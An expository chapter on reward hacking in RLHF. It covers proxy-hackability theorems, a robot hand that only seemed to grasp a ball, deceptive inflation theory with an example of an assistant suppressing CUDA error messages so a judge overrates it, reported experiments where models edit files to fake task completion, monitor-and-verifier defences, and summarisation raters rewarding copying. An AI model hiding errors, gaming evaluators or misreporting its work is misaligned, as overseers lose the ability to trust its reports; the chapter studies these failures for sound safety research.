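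Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy may leave some rooms out:

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy counting attic and bedroom | Proxy counting attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
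| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, though it sometimes gives equal scores to plans that differ in value.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days, while another cleans only the attic, every day. The first is worth 1.5 a day to the owner and the second 1. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives them 0.5 and 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

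Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, then a proxy is unhackable on it only if the proxy gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. (A proxy is also unhackable if the true reward gives every policy the same score.) Roughly, a set meets the condition if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random meets it. So does the set of policies whose reward is within some fixed distance of the best, so ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the problem.

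The reason is that average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. The true reward and the proxy are both linear functions of these frequencies, so each has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ at all, some small change in the frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and a small enough change stays within an open set.

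Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The robot's eight fixed cleaning plans meet these conditions.

The stricter result applies to language models, to the extent that the theorem's simplified setting describes them, because they sample their words at random. A cap on KL divergence can limit how much true reward a policy loses, but it can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable. As long as the starting model gives every possible output some probability, the policies within the cap include an open set around that model, so the result still applies.

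The theorem also applies if we treat human approval as the proxy and real quality as the true reward. Unless approval ranks every policy exactly as quality does, some change in policy raises approval and lowers quality. This generalizes the premise that judges' mistakes let some outputs win more approval than better work. We can't infer from the theorem how large the mistakes are or whether training will find them.

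Skalse and colleagues write that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true objective, including cases where an agent could do enormous good that the proxy doesn't reward. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue one. They suggest that future work should weight disagreements by how likely they are to come up in training. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which hacking occurs when pursuing a proxy takes a system outside a reference range of behaviour and the system does worse on the true objective there. The paper's remedy resembles the KL penalty.

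### Whether the early cases bear on language models

The boat, the brick and the stranded car have four features in common:

- The flaw is in written code, where a programmer can look for it.
- Any onlooker can see that the agent has failed.
- The agent has no picture of a judge. It learns which actions earn points, and nothing in its training tells it that a person wanted something else.
- Rewriting the reward repairs the behaviour.

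The fit isn't perfect. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the boat on a better score, though rewarding progress round the course would be an obvious fix. Some of the failures Pan and colleagues found are hard to see. They had to price emergency visits at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit to show that the larger networks' diabetes treatment cost more. Another well-known case of the period, a robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, did involve human judges.

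Because of these features, one could object that such cases are weak evidence about language models. RLHF doesn't rely on a handwritten reward, and a person asked to rate the boat would have marked it down at once. Clark and Amodei similarly suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, and that an agent trained to imitate human players would have tried to finish the race. The example could therefore support using human judges.

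As the objection says, a badly placed target does not show which mistakes people make when they read. Krakovna and colleagues answer a related complaint, that agents which exploit simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant to the real world. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and that such assumptions become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Popov and colleagues assumed that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the arm's grip. A rater makes the same sort of mistake, without writing any code, by assuming that an answer with many references must be well researched.

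Developers are also using rewards written in code again, in the form of software tests that coding agents have learned to game. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* points out that developers need an automated reward to train language models on agentic tasks with reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested the comparison more directly by giving language models text versions of small grid puzzles from earlier safety research, including a boat race in which stepping onto arrow tiles earns points. The prompts described the available actions but not the goal or the reward. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, much like the boat in the lagoon, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

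This is weaker evidence of hacking than it looks. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the visible reward, while the model that raced properly averaged 24.1, so looping was a poor way to earn points as well as to race. Some of the failures also came from models not knowing the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score on the hidden measure of real performance rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Their training experiments are closer to the original cases. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in several of the puzzles, that reward rose, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes fell.

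Language models differ most from the early agents in what they know before reinforcement learning begins. The CoastRunners agent could find its lagoon only by trial and error, but a language model has read a great deal about what people approve of before anyone scores its first answer. One of Turner's arguments against expecting trained systems to pursue reward was that they wouldn't know about reward early in training, when their goals were forming. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws that argument for language models, because they have already learned the concept of reward from text. He still thinks that the hacking seen so far consists almost entirely of unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code, rather than pursuit of reward for its own sake.

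## A robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball

The year after the boat race, OpenAI and DeepMind replaced handwritten rewards with human judgements, one of the remedies Clark and Amodei had suggested. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell, which took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

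A reward model learned to predict these choices, using the same formula that developers later applied to language models. The agent learned to score highly on the reward model and never received the game's own score. As the agent's behaviour changed, the researchers kept sending people new clips, favouring pairs for which several versions of the reward model gave different predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

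In one test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), contrasts this with a reward function that took two hours to write by hand and produced a clumsier flip. The task suited the method well because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define, and everything that matters about it is visible in the clip. The researchers also judged the backflips themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

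The researchers knew that a judge can't score what a clip doesn't show. The standard rewards for their robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. According to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the preprint of the same paper, they removed this penalty because a person watching the robot can't see torque.

### The hand and the camera

OpenAI's post also describes a failure the paper does not report. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to hold the ball.

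The raters approved because they were watching a flat image from one viewpoint. A flat image loses most information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand around it. More careful raters would have had the same difficulty. In the paper's other robotics tasks, the instructions told raters to judge only by events they actually saw in the clip, and a rater who followed that advice here could have sincerely reported seeing a grasp.

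OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth and tell whether the hand was around the ball or only in front of it.

Another failure in the same project had a different cause. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model had to estimate the value of situations on which nobody had given feedback, and could overestimate it. Anyone shown the endless volley could have marked it down, so the remedy for this reward-model error was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training. With the robot hand, more comparisons from the same camera would have trained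 the reward model to give the trick high scores more reliably.

The hand differs from the boat, the brick and the stranded car, where the flaw was in written code. Its reward came from people who understood the task but could not see clearly whether the hand had done it.

Nothing suggests that the agent knew anyone was watching, though OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators". Hovering in roughly the right place is presumably just easier to find by chance than a firm grip.

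The case is only slight evidence about advanced systems. OpenAI doesn't say how many raters approved or how often, or how the researchers noticed the problem. The researchers had the advantage of working in a simulator, which holds the exact positions of the hand and the ball. They could also work out what information the raters lacked, which developers must do before they can know to add depth lines.

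### Scoring what the judge believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of this kind of failure in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent has full information about its surroundings, but the judge sees only part of what happens, as with the diamond vault and its camera. The judge scores what they believe happened.

Write s for everything that happens in one run of the agent, O(s) for the part the judge sees, and G(s) for the run's true value to the judge. After seeing O(s), the judge considers each run s′ that might have produced it and gives it a probability, B(s′ | O(s)). The run's apparent value is the average of the true values, weighted by these probabilities:

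G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0, and that a rater who sees the hand over the ball thinks a grasp is 90 per cent likely. The rater gives both a grasp and a miss an apparent value of 0.9. This overrates the miss by 0.9 and underrates the grasp by 0.1. Lang and colleagues call these amounts the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

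E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They assume that developers have unlimited comparisons, so the reward model learns the apparent values exactly and any difference between the reward and the true value is judge error. Let J_true(π) and J_obs(π) be the average true and apparent values of the runs of a policy π. RLHF then favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one:

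- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J_true are both lower than the reference policy's.

In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making the judge overestimate how well it did. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend this. In overjustification, the agent gives the judge a more accurate picture but loses more than it gains by doing so. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Going through last week's work for the full hour would inform the adviser better but waste most of the meeting.

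Their main theorem is that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't also have the highest J_obs, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that a run can be overrated or underrated but not both, so for any policy

J_obs − J_true = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the favoured one raises J_obs and lowers J_true, so the left-hand side increases. The right-hand side must increase too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. The policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation if overestimation rises, and of overjustification if underestimation falls.

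The proof follows mostly from the definitions. Any policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse must benefit from some change in the judge's errors, and the theorem lists the two possible changes. The theorem does not estimate how often RLHF favours such a policy.

### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant sets up a computer. It installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The judge sees only a log, and the assistant can hide a failed installation by adding a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages.

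Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure, because the judge dislikes concealment. Suppose that half of CUDA attempts succeed. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the judge thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failed CUDA attempt.

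| After installing the drivers | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A successful installation is worth 11 points and a logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The judge can see either outcome in the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, but when the log shows only the drivers, the judge averages the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure and gets −2. Concealment therefore raises the apparent value of a failure from −4 to −2, even though the actual value falls to −5. The judge overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

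Hiding a failure still earns a better score in this example, even though the judge is already suspicious. It stops helping only when the judge thinks that more than five in six logs without CUDA conceal a failure. In general, if the judge deducts r extra points for concealment, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so a judge who penalizes concealment more heavily needs less suspicion to discourage it.

Extra suspicion can cause the opposite failure, called overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time and that the judge's suspicion is 90 per cent. The assistant should now stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the judge would probably take the resulting log for a concealed failure and value it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any errors is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours attempting an installation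 that will probably fail, because the attempt lets the assistant show that it has nothing to hide.

RLHF would not favour stopping here, however little the judge trusts the log. If the assistant tries CUDA and hides any errors, a failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success produces a better one. The same reasoning applies to any attempt that is unlikely to succeed, if the agent can hide its failure.

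In a second example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a numerical library. This time a successful installation is silent unless the assistant asks for detailed messages, which the judge finds annoying. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and the messages lower the score by 1 point. If the judge is 90 per cent confident that silence means success, RLHF favours an assistant that never tries to install NumPy, and the judge overestimates its work by 4.5 points. If the judge is only 10 per cent confident, RLHF favours an assistant that asks for the messages.

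Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training agents on the choices of a simulated judge. The agents switched behaviour exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they aren't evidence about people, because the judge was a program that followed the theory's assumptions.

### What developers would need to know about the judge

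Standard RLHF treats a judge's choice as an evaluation of what actually happened. If developers knew what the judge believed had happened, they could treat the choice as an evaluation of that instead. For example, if a judge approved of the robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, the developers could reward grasping.

To do this, a learning system needs the probabilities B for everything the judge might see. These probabilities can differ from person to person. The system also needs a model of how judges turn values into choices, for which Lang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula. Their main result also requires the system to have what the judge saw, though they relax this requirement in an appendix.

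Even all of this may not be enough. The judge's choices reveal the average value of the runs they consider possible, and different sets of true values can have the same averages. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the true values, up to a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best, only if the following condition holds. There must be no way of changing the rewards that alters the value of some run but leaves the judge's average the same for everything they might see. In the notation of linear algebra, the condition is

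ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

where ker B contains the changes in value that B averages out to zero, and im Γ contains those that some change in the rewards could produce.

The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. Suppose a judge who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely. The judge's choices then determine only the average of the two rewards, which is 10. Rewards of 10 and 10 are consistent with those choices, but so are 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success where the assistant had arranged to hide errors. A system that inferred the second pair would learn to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs.

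The NumPy example meets the condition. Only one log is ambiguous. It could mean that the assistant stopped after Python or that NumPy installed silently. We can infer the value of stopping from the judge's choices about other logs. If the judge is 90 per cent confident of a silent success and values the ambiguous log at 4.5 points more than stopping, then a silent success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

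When the condition holds, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the true values. Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method on four versions of their two examples in which standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. It found the truly best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the judge's choices in that case left the true values ambiguous.

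### Limits of the theory and later work

The probabilities B stay fixed however the agent behaves, but people learn from being fooled. Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of a judge who knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about it. For that judge, J_obs equals J_true, and the agent gains nothing from concealment. In the CUDA example, such a judge would know that an assistant that always hides its errors has failed whenever CUDA is missing from the log. Real raters fall between this ideal judge and one whose beliefs never change. Learning about the trick wouldn't have solved the problem with the hand, because raters without depth lines could only have become more suspicious of all grasps, including real ones.

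The theory describes the policy that does best on unlimited comparisons. Training may never reach that policy, for instance because the agent never tries hiding an error. But a real reward model also adds its own errors.

Two of the other simplifications matter especially for work done in language. The theory leaves out agents that directly tell the judge what they have done, such as a system that manages someone's savings and reports gains it hasn't made. It also assumes that the judge's ignorance comes from missing observations, but someone can read every line of an answer and still not know whether it is right.

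Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to cover this last case. They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so they describe a judge's belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems to be present. For example, one feature of a mathematical proof might be its correctness, which a judge who sees the whole proof can still get wrong because they lack the competence to check it.

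Developers can recover the judge's values in this version if the judge's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose a reader cares about accuracy and clarity but assumes that every clear answer is accurate and every unclear one is inaccurate. Developers can learn from the reader's scores how much the reader values the two together, but not how much the reader values each. Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need an exact model of the judge, as long as the model they use is flexible enough to represent the judge's real values and feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they haven't tested this.

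Lang and Forré also point to experiments that have produced the predicted failure. In a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, by Denison and colleagues, a language model made a checklist appear complete by changing a file without the evaluator's knowledge. Both experiments used artificial judges, so they show that training can lead a system to exploit a judge's limited view, but not how easily people would be fooled.

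A judge may also lack information because the consequences haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, where the judge's interests don't extend beyond the interaction. A customer might be delighted with an assistant's recommendation and regret it a week later. Showing the customer more of what the assistant did might not have helped, because the customer's mistake was about the future.

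Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply the theory to language-model agents whose judges see mainly the final result. They object that the theory requires someone to specify the judge's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for free-form text. So they train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of the agent's actions and point out deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one.

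The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors appears 1 point better on average than logging them, and a failure occurs in half of the runs. A monitor that caught every hidden failure would therefore need to deduct more than 2 points for each one. Li and colleagues prove that large enough penalties remove the incentive to deceive even if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are small enough that accurate reports still earn the monitor more than false ones.

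The researchers tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They report that it reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0 per cent more than the best alternative. It also beat the best alternatives on tasks completed without deception, by 15.3 per cent on search questions and 39.8 per cent in a simulated shop. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

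Like the depth lines, this method supplies information that the original judge lacked. It requires a full record of what the agent did, and the verifier upholds only accusations that the record supports. If an agent hides an error message, the command it used stays in the record for the monitor to find. But the record may contain nothing that shows a persuasive answer is wrong.

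## Summaries that raters preferred to human ones

In an early large experiment that trained a language model to summarise from human judgements, raters strongly preferred summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This happened even though someone judging a summary of a short article can see the whole article, unlike in the robot hand example, where the ball was hidden behind the hand.

### A model that learned to copy

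*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method from the Atari and robot experiments to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Two of the four tasks were about style, and required the model to continue a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

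The other two tasks were summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both collections include human-written summaries, called references. Reddit users often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and the news sites print a few highlights with each article. Freelance workers hired through the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The main model for each task learned from 60,000 of these choices, which the researchers collected throughout training as the model's summaries changed.

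To evaluate the results, they took 1,024 texts from each collection and asked three raters to choose between summaries of each one. These are the shares of texts on which most raters preferred the first summary to the second:

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model over a model taught to imitate the references | 97% | 80% |
| Trained model over the human reference | 96% | 84% |
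| Trained model over the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| The text's first three sentences over the human reference | 97% | 89% |

The trained model's summaries easily beat the human ones but lost to those produced by a rule that needs no model. Ziegler and colleagues found that the trained model mostly copied. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles, although they had not built in anything to encourage copying.

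The model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the source's first three words for 28 per cent of Reddit posts overall, but for only 0.2 per cent of posts that opened with "hi", "so" or something similar. The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so human feedback may not be the cause.

Copying also had an advantage, because a sentence taken whole from an article is usually still true in the summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection, and the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The model taught to imitate the references did so in only 8 and 19. It wrote in its own words but often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly, so raters who preferred the copying model to this one were probably right.

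### What the raters were checking

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to mark down summaries that included information not in the text, but didn't mention copying. The original model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the habit. On this account, the raters correctly followed incomplete instructions.

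That doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that some raters looked mainly for copied sentences as a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the article takes much less time than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful to it. OpenAI concluded in its announcement of the work that the models were "likely exploiting" the raters' reliance on simple heuristics.

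The evidence that raters did this is indirect and comes from how often people agreed. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two people picking at random would agree 25 per cent of the time. Two researchers agreed 61 per cent of the time, two raters 46 per cent, and a researcher and a rater only 38 per cent. If the raters had been applying the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, because two raters would both be making random mistakes. That was the pattern on the cheerfulness task, where raters agreed with researchers 44 per cent of the time and with each other 38 per cent. On summaries, the raters seem to have shared a standard that the researchers didn't. This is only suggestive, because the researchers' figures come from 100 questions and have a margin of about 5 points.

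Scale's quality checks were poorly suited to catching a shared shortcut. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed workers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters used the shortcut too, a worker who used it would pass. The test questions also used summaries from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real questions as training changed the model. By the time the company identified a poor worker, some of that worker's choices might already have been used to train the reward model.

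### Closer work with the raters

OpenAI tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), using larger models in the style of GPT-3 and changing how it dealt with raters. The researchers collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the comparisons. They also defined the task as writing the best possible summary "according to our judgments", and hired raters only because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

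The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. They then gave new raters paid training, sometimes telling them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The raters shared a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. Raters were paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. The researchers dismissed those who performed worst.

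Before reading the original post, raters also wrote down what they thought each summary meant. Someone who has just read the post can easily fill the gaps in a confusing summary without noticing them.

On a sample of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 73 per cent at which researchers agreed with each other. These figures look much better than those from 2019 partly because raters were now choosing between two summaries instead of four, so chance alone gives 50 per cent. We can allow for this by rescaling so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

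| | 2019, Reddit summaries | 2020, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Researcher and rater | 38% (rescaled: 0.17) | 77% (rescaled: 0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% (rescaled: 0.48) | 73% (rescaled: 0.46) |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, but the raters, who had barely shared the researchers' standard, now matched it. The 77 per cent figure comes from summaries by a single small model and excludes cases where someone had no preference. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73 per cent for the whole training set, still a large improvement.

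Some of the remaining disagreement comes from hard choices. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly reported that she had doubts about trying on dresses but gave a better sense of her situation. The other was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four raters chose the first and three the second. Asking several people helps in such cases, and taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

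The new ratings also provide a rough check on those from 2019. The earlier raters had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary 97 per cent of the time, but the new raters scored simple copying badly. The opening of a post is often just the writer's age and some background, so the earlier preference looks like a mistake.

On news articles, however, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the references. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 of the most lopsided cases and mostly agreed with the raters. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article, probably because the sites had written the highlights for people who had already seen the headline. One reference described robots made from old car parts but left out the main news, that a Dutch firm had hired them to pole-dance at a London event.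 The raters of 2019 may therefore have been partly right about news, whatever shortcut they used.

### Better than the references

Stiennon and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit posts, using close to 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human references 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained to imitate the references, 43 per cent of the time. The feedback-trained models didn't copy more from the posts. The larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 46 per cent on a measure of overlap with the post, while an imitation model of the same size scored 49 per cent.

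The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries a rater will prefer, based on which systems wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the feedback-trained models' scores against the references by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model was still preferred about 65 per cent of the time.

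Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the imitation model of the same size. Whether that third was undeserved is partly a matter of taste, since a reader may want the extra detail. The correction also deals only with length, so the corrected figure would still include any bias raters had toward a certain tone.

### Optimising too far

These models had a KL penalty to keep them close to their starting point. The researchers also trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the references. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

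The most heavily optimised policy wrote formulaic summaries. For a post about a broken fridge, its summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with swearing about the landlord and a desperate plea for help. Many of its other summaries also described people stubbornly "postponeeing" things. They still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

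Tests of the finished reward models found weaknesses of the sort such a policy can exploit. The smaller model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The larger model preferred a post's title written twice to the title written once about 42 per cent of the time. It also undervalued brevity. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76 per cent of the time, but the model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time.

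This is reward-model error, and new human comparisons were enough to reveal it. Later researchers fitted curves to this rise and fall. The copying in 2019 was closer to judge error. When Ziegler and colleagues asked raters for new comparisons, the raters confirmed that they liked the copied summaries, and the problem became visible only because the researchers disagreed with them. It isn't a pure case of judge error, since "real quality" here means the researchers' opinion, and copying the start of a news article often makes a decent summary.

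### When the human example is no longer the standard

Ziegler and colleagues called it "worrisome" that raters preferred their model's summaries to the human references. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues reported the same kind of win as their main result. The model may write better summaries than people do, or the raters may reward the wrong thing, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone. Stiennon and colleagues could treat their result as good news because they had checked that they agreed with the raters.

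Until then, human summaries had been the standard for measuring progress. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably well while the reference is better than the output, because a closer match is then usually an improvement. Once the output is better, a difference from the reference could be a fault or an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that the summary raters preferred also scored higher on ROUGE about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from an imitation model, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when both came from a feedback-trained model.

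In many other tasks, a system's performance is no harder to measure once it surpasses people. A boat in a racing game can still be timed round the course when it beats every human player. Summary quality has no comparable measure, so judging it depends on readers' opinions.

Some researchers have since stopped treating human summaries as the standard. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reported that evaluators preferred summaries by large language models to human ones on every task it tested. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) trained smaller models on summaries written by larger ones, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scored small models by their similarity to such summaries, partly because the datasets' own references were poor. This is a sensible response to poor references, but if the larger models have picked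 up habits that please raters without informing them, the smaller models will score well for having the same habits.

Judges with relevant training can also prefer model summaries. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics generally scored language models' summaries higher than human ones, without knowing which were which.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found instead that annotators preferred human summaries. They compared these with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese fiction to EU law. Annotators rated each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and also ranked the summaries overall. They ranked the human summary above the model's between 66 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries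 scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, though GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. The human advantage on informativeness and faithfulness grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries, which the models couldn't have seen in training.

Liu and colleagues argue that raters in earlier studies favoured model summaries because they gave only a single overall preference, in which fluent writing can make up for missing information. Their own results don't quite establish this, since their annotators also favoured the human summaries in the overall ranking. Rating informativeness and faithfulness separately may have made the annotators more careful, or the human summaries may have been better than those in earlier studies.

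Liu and colleagues also question the earlier counts of factual errors. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* counted 62 hallucinated sentences in human summaries of multiple news stories and only 5 in GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues object that checking against the source alone treats any added fact as an error, which penalises writers who supply true background. When they checked claims against outside sources, the human summaries came out slightly more accurate than the models'.

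The reference summaries that models beat in 2020 were written by Reddit users at the end of their own posts, so they were far from the best that people can do. Researchers can pay for better summaries to compare models against, though Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect good ones on the scale of their comparisons. If models overtake the better writers, those summaries will also stop being a standard for models to reach.

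### Why fluency misleads

People reasonably take clear writing as a sign of quality, because a person who summarises an article clearly has usually understood it. This doesn't hold for language models, which learn to write fluently from enormous amounts of text and can do so whether or not a sentence is true. Ziegler and colleagues described the output of their models trained without human feedback as "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies".

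Raters also can't use fluency to tell summaries apart when all of them are fluent. All the models that Stiennon and colleagues tested scored highly on coherence, so the important differences were in accuracy and coverage, which raters can judge only by checking the source. Good prose doesn't always mislead raters, though. The raters in the 2019 study preferred clumsy copied sentences to fluent false ones, so their shortcut at least protected them from invented claims.

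### What the repair depended on

To improve the raters' judgements, Stiennon and colleagues compared them with their own. This worked because the posts were short and about everyday matters, more than half of them about relationships, so a researcher could read one and form an opinion in a minute or two. Even so, the training set took thousands of hours of raters' time and a lot of the researchers' time.

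Training raters to match the researchers also passes on the researchers' mistakes. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* used its own authors as judges because crowd workers agreed so little, but warned that a stricter procedure might produce "artificial" agreement that hides real differences in what people want. Stiennon and colleagues thought that on more contentious tasks the researchers' opinion shouldn't be the standard, and that the people a system affects should help define good behaviour.

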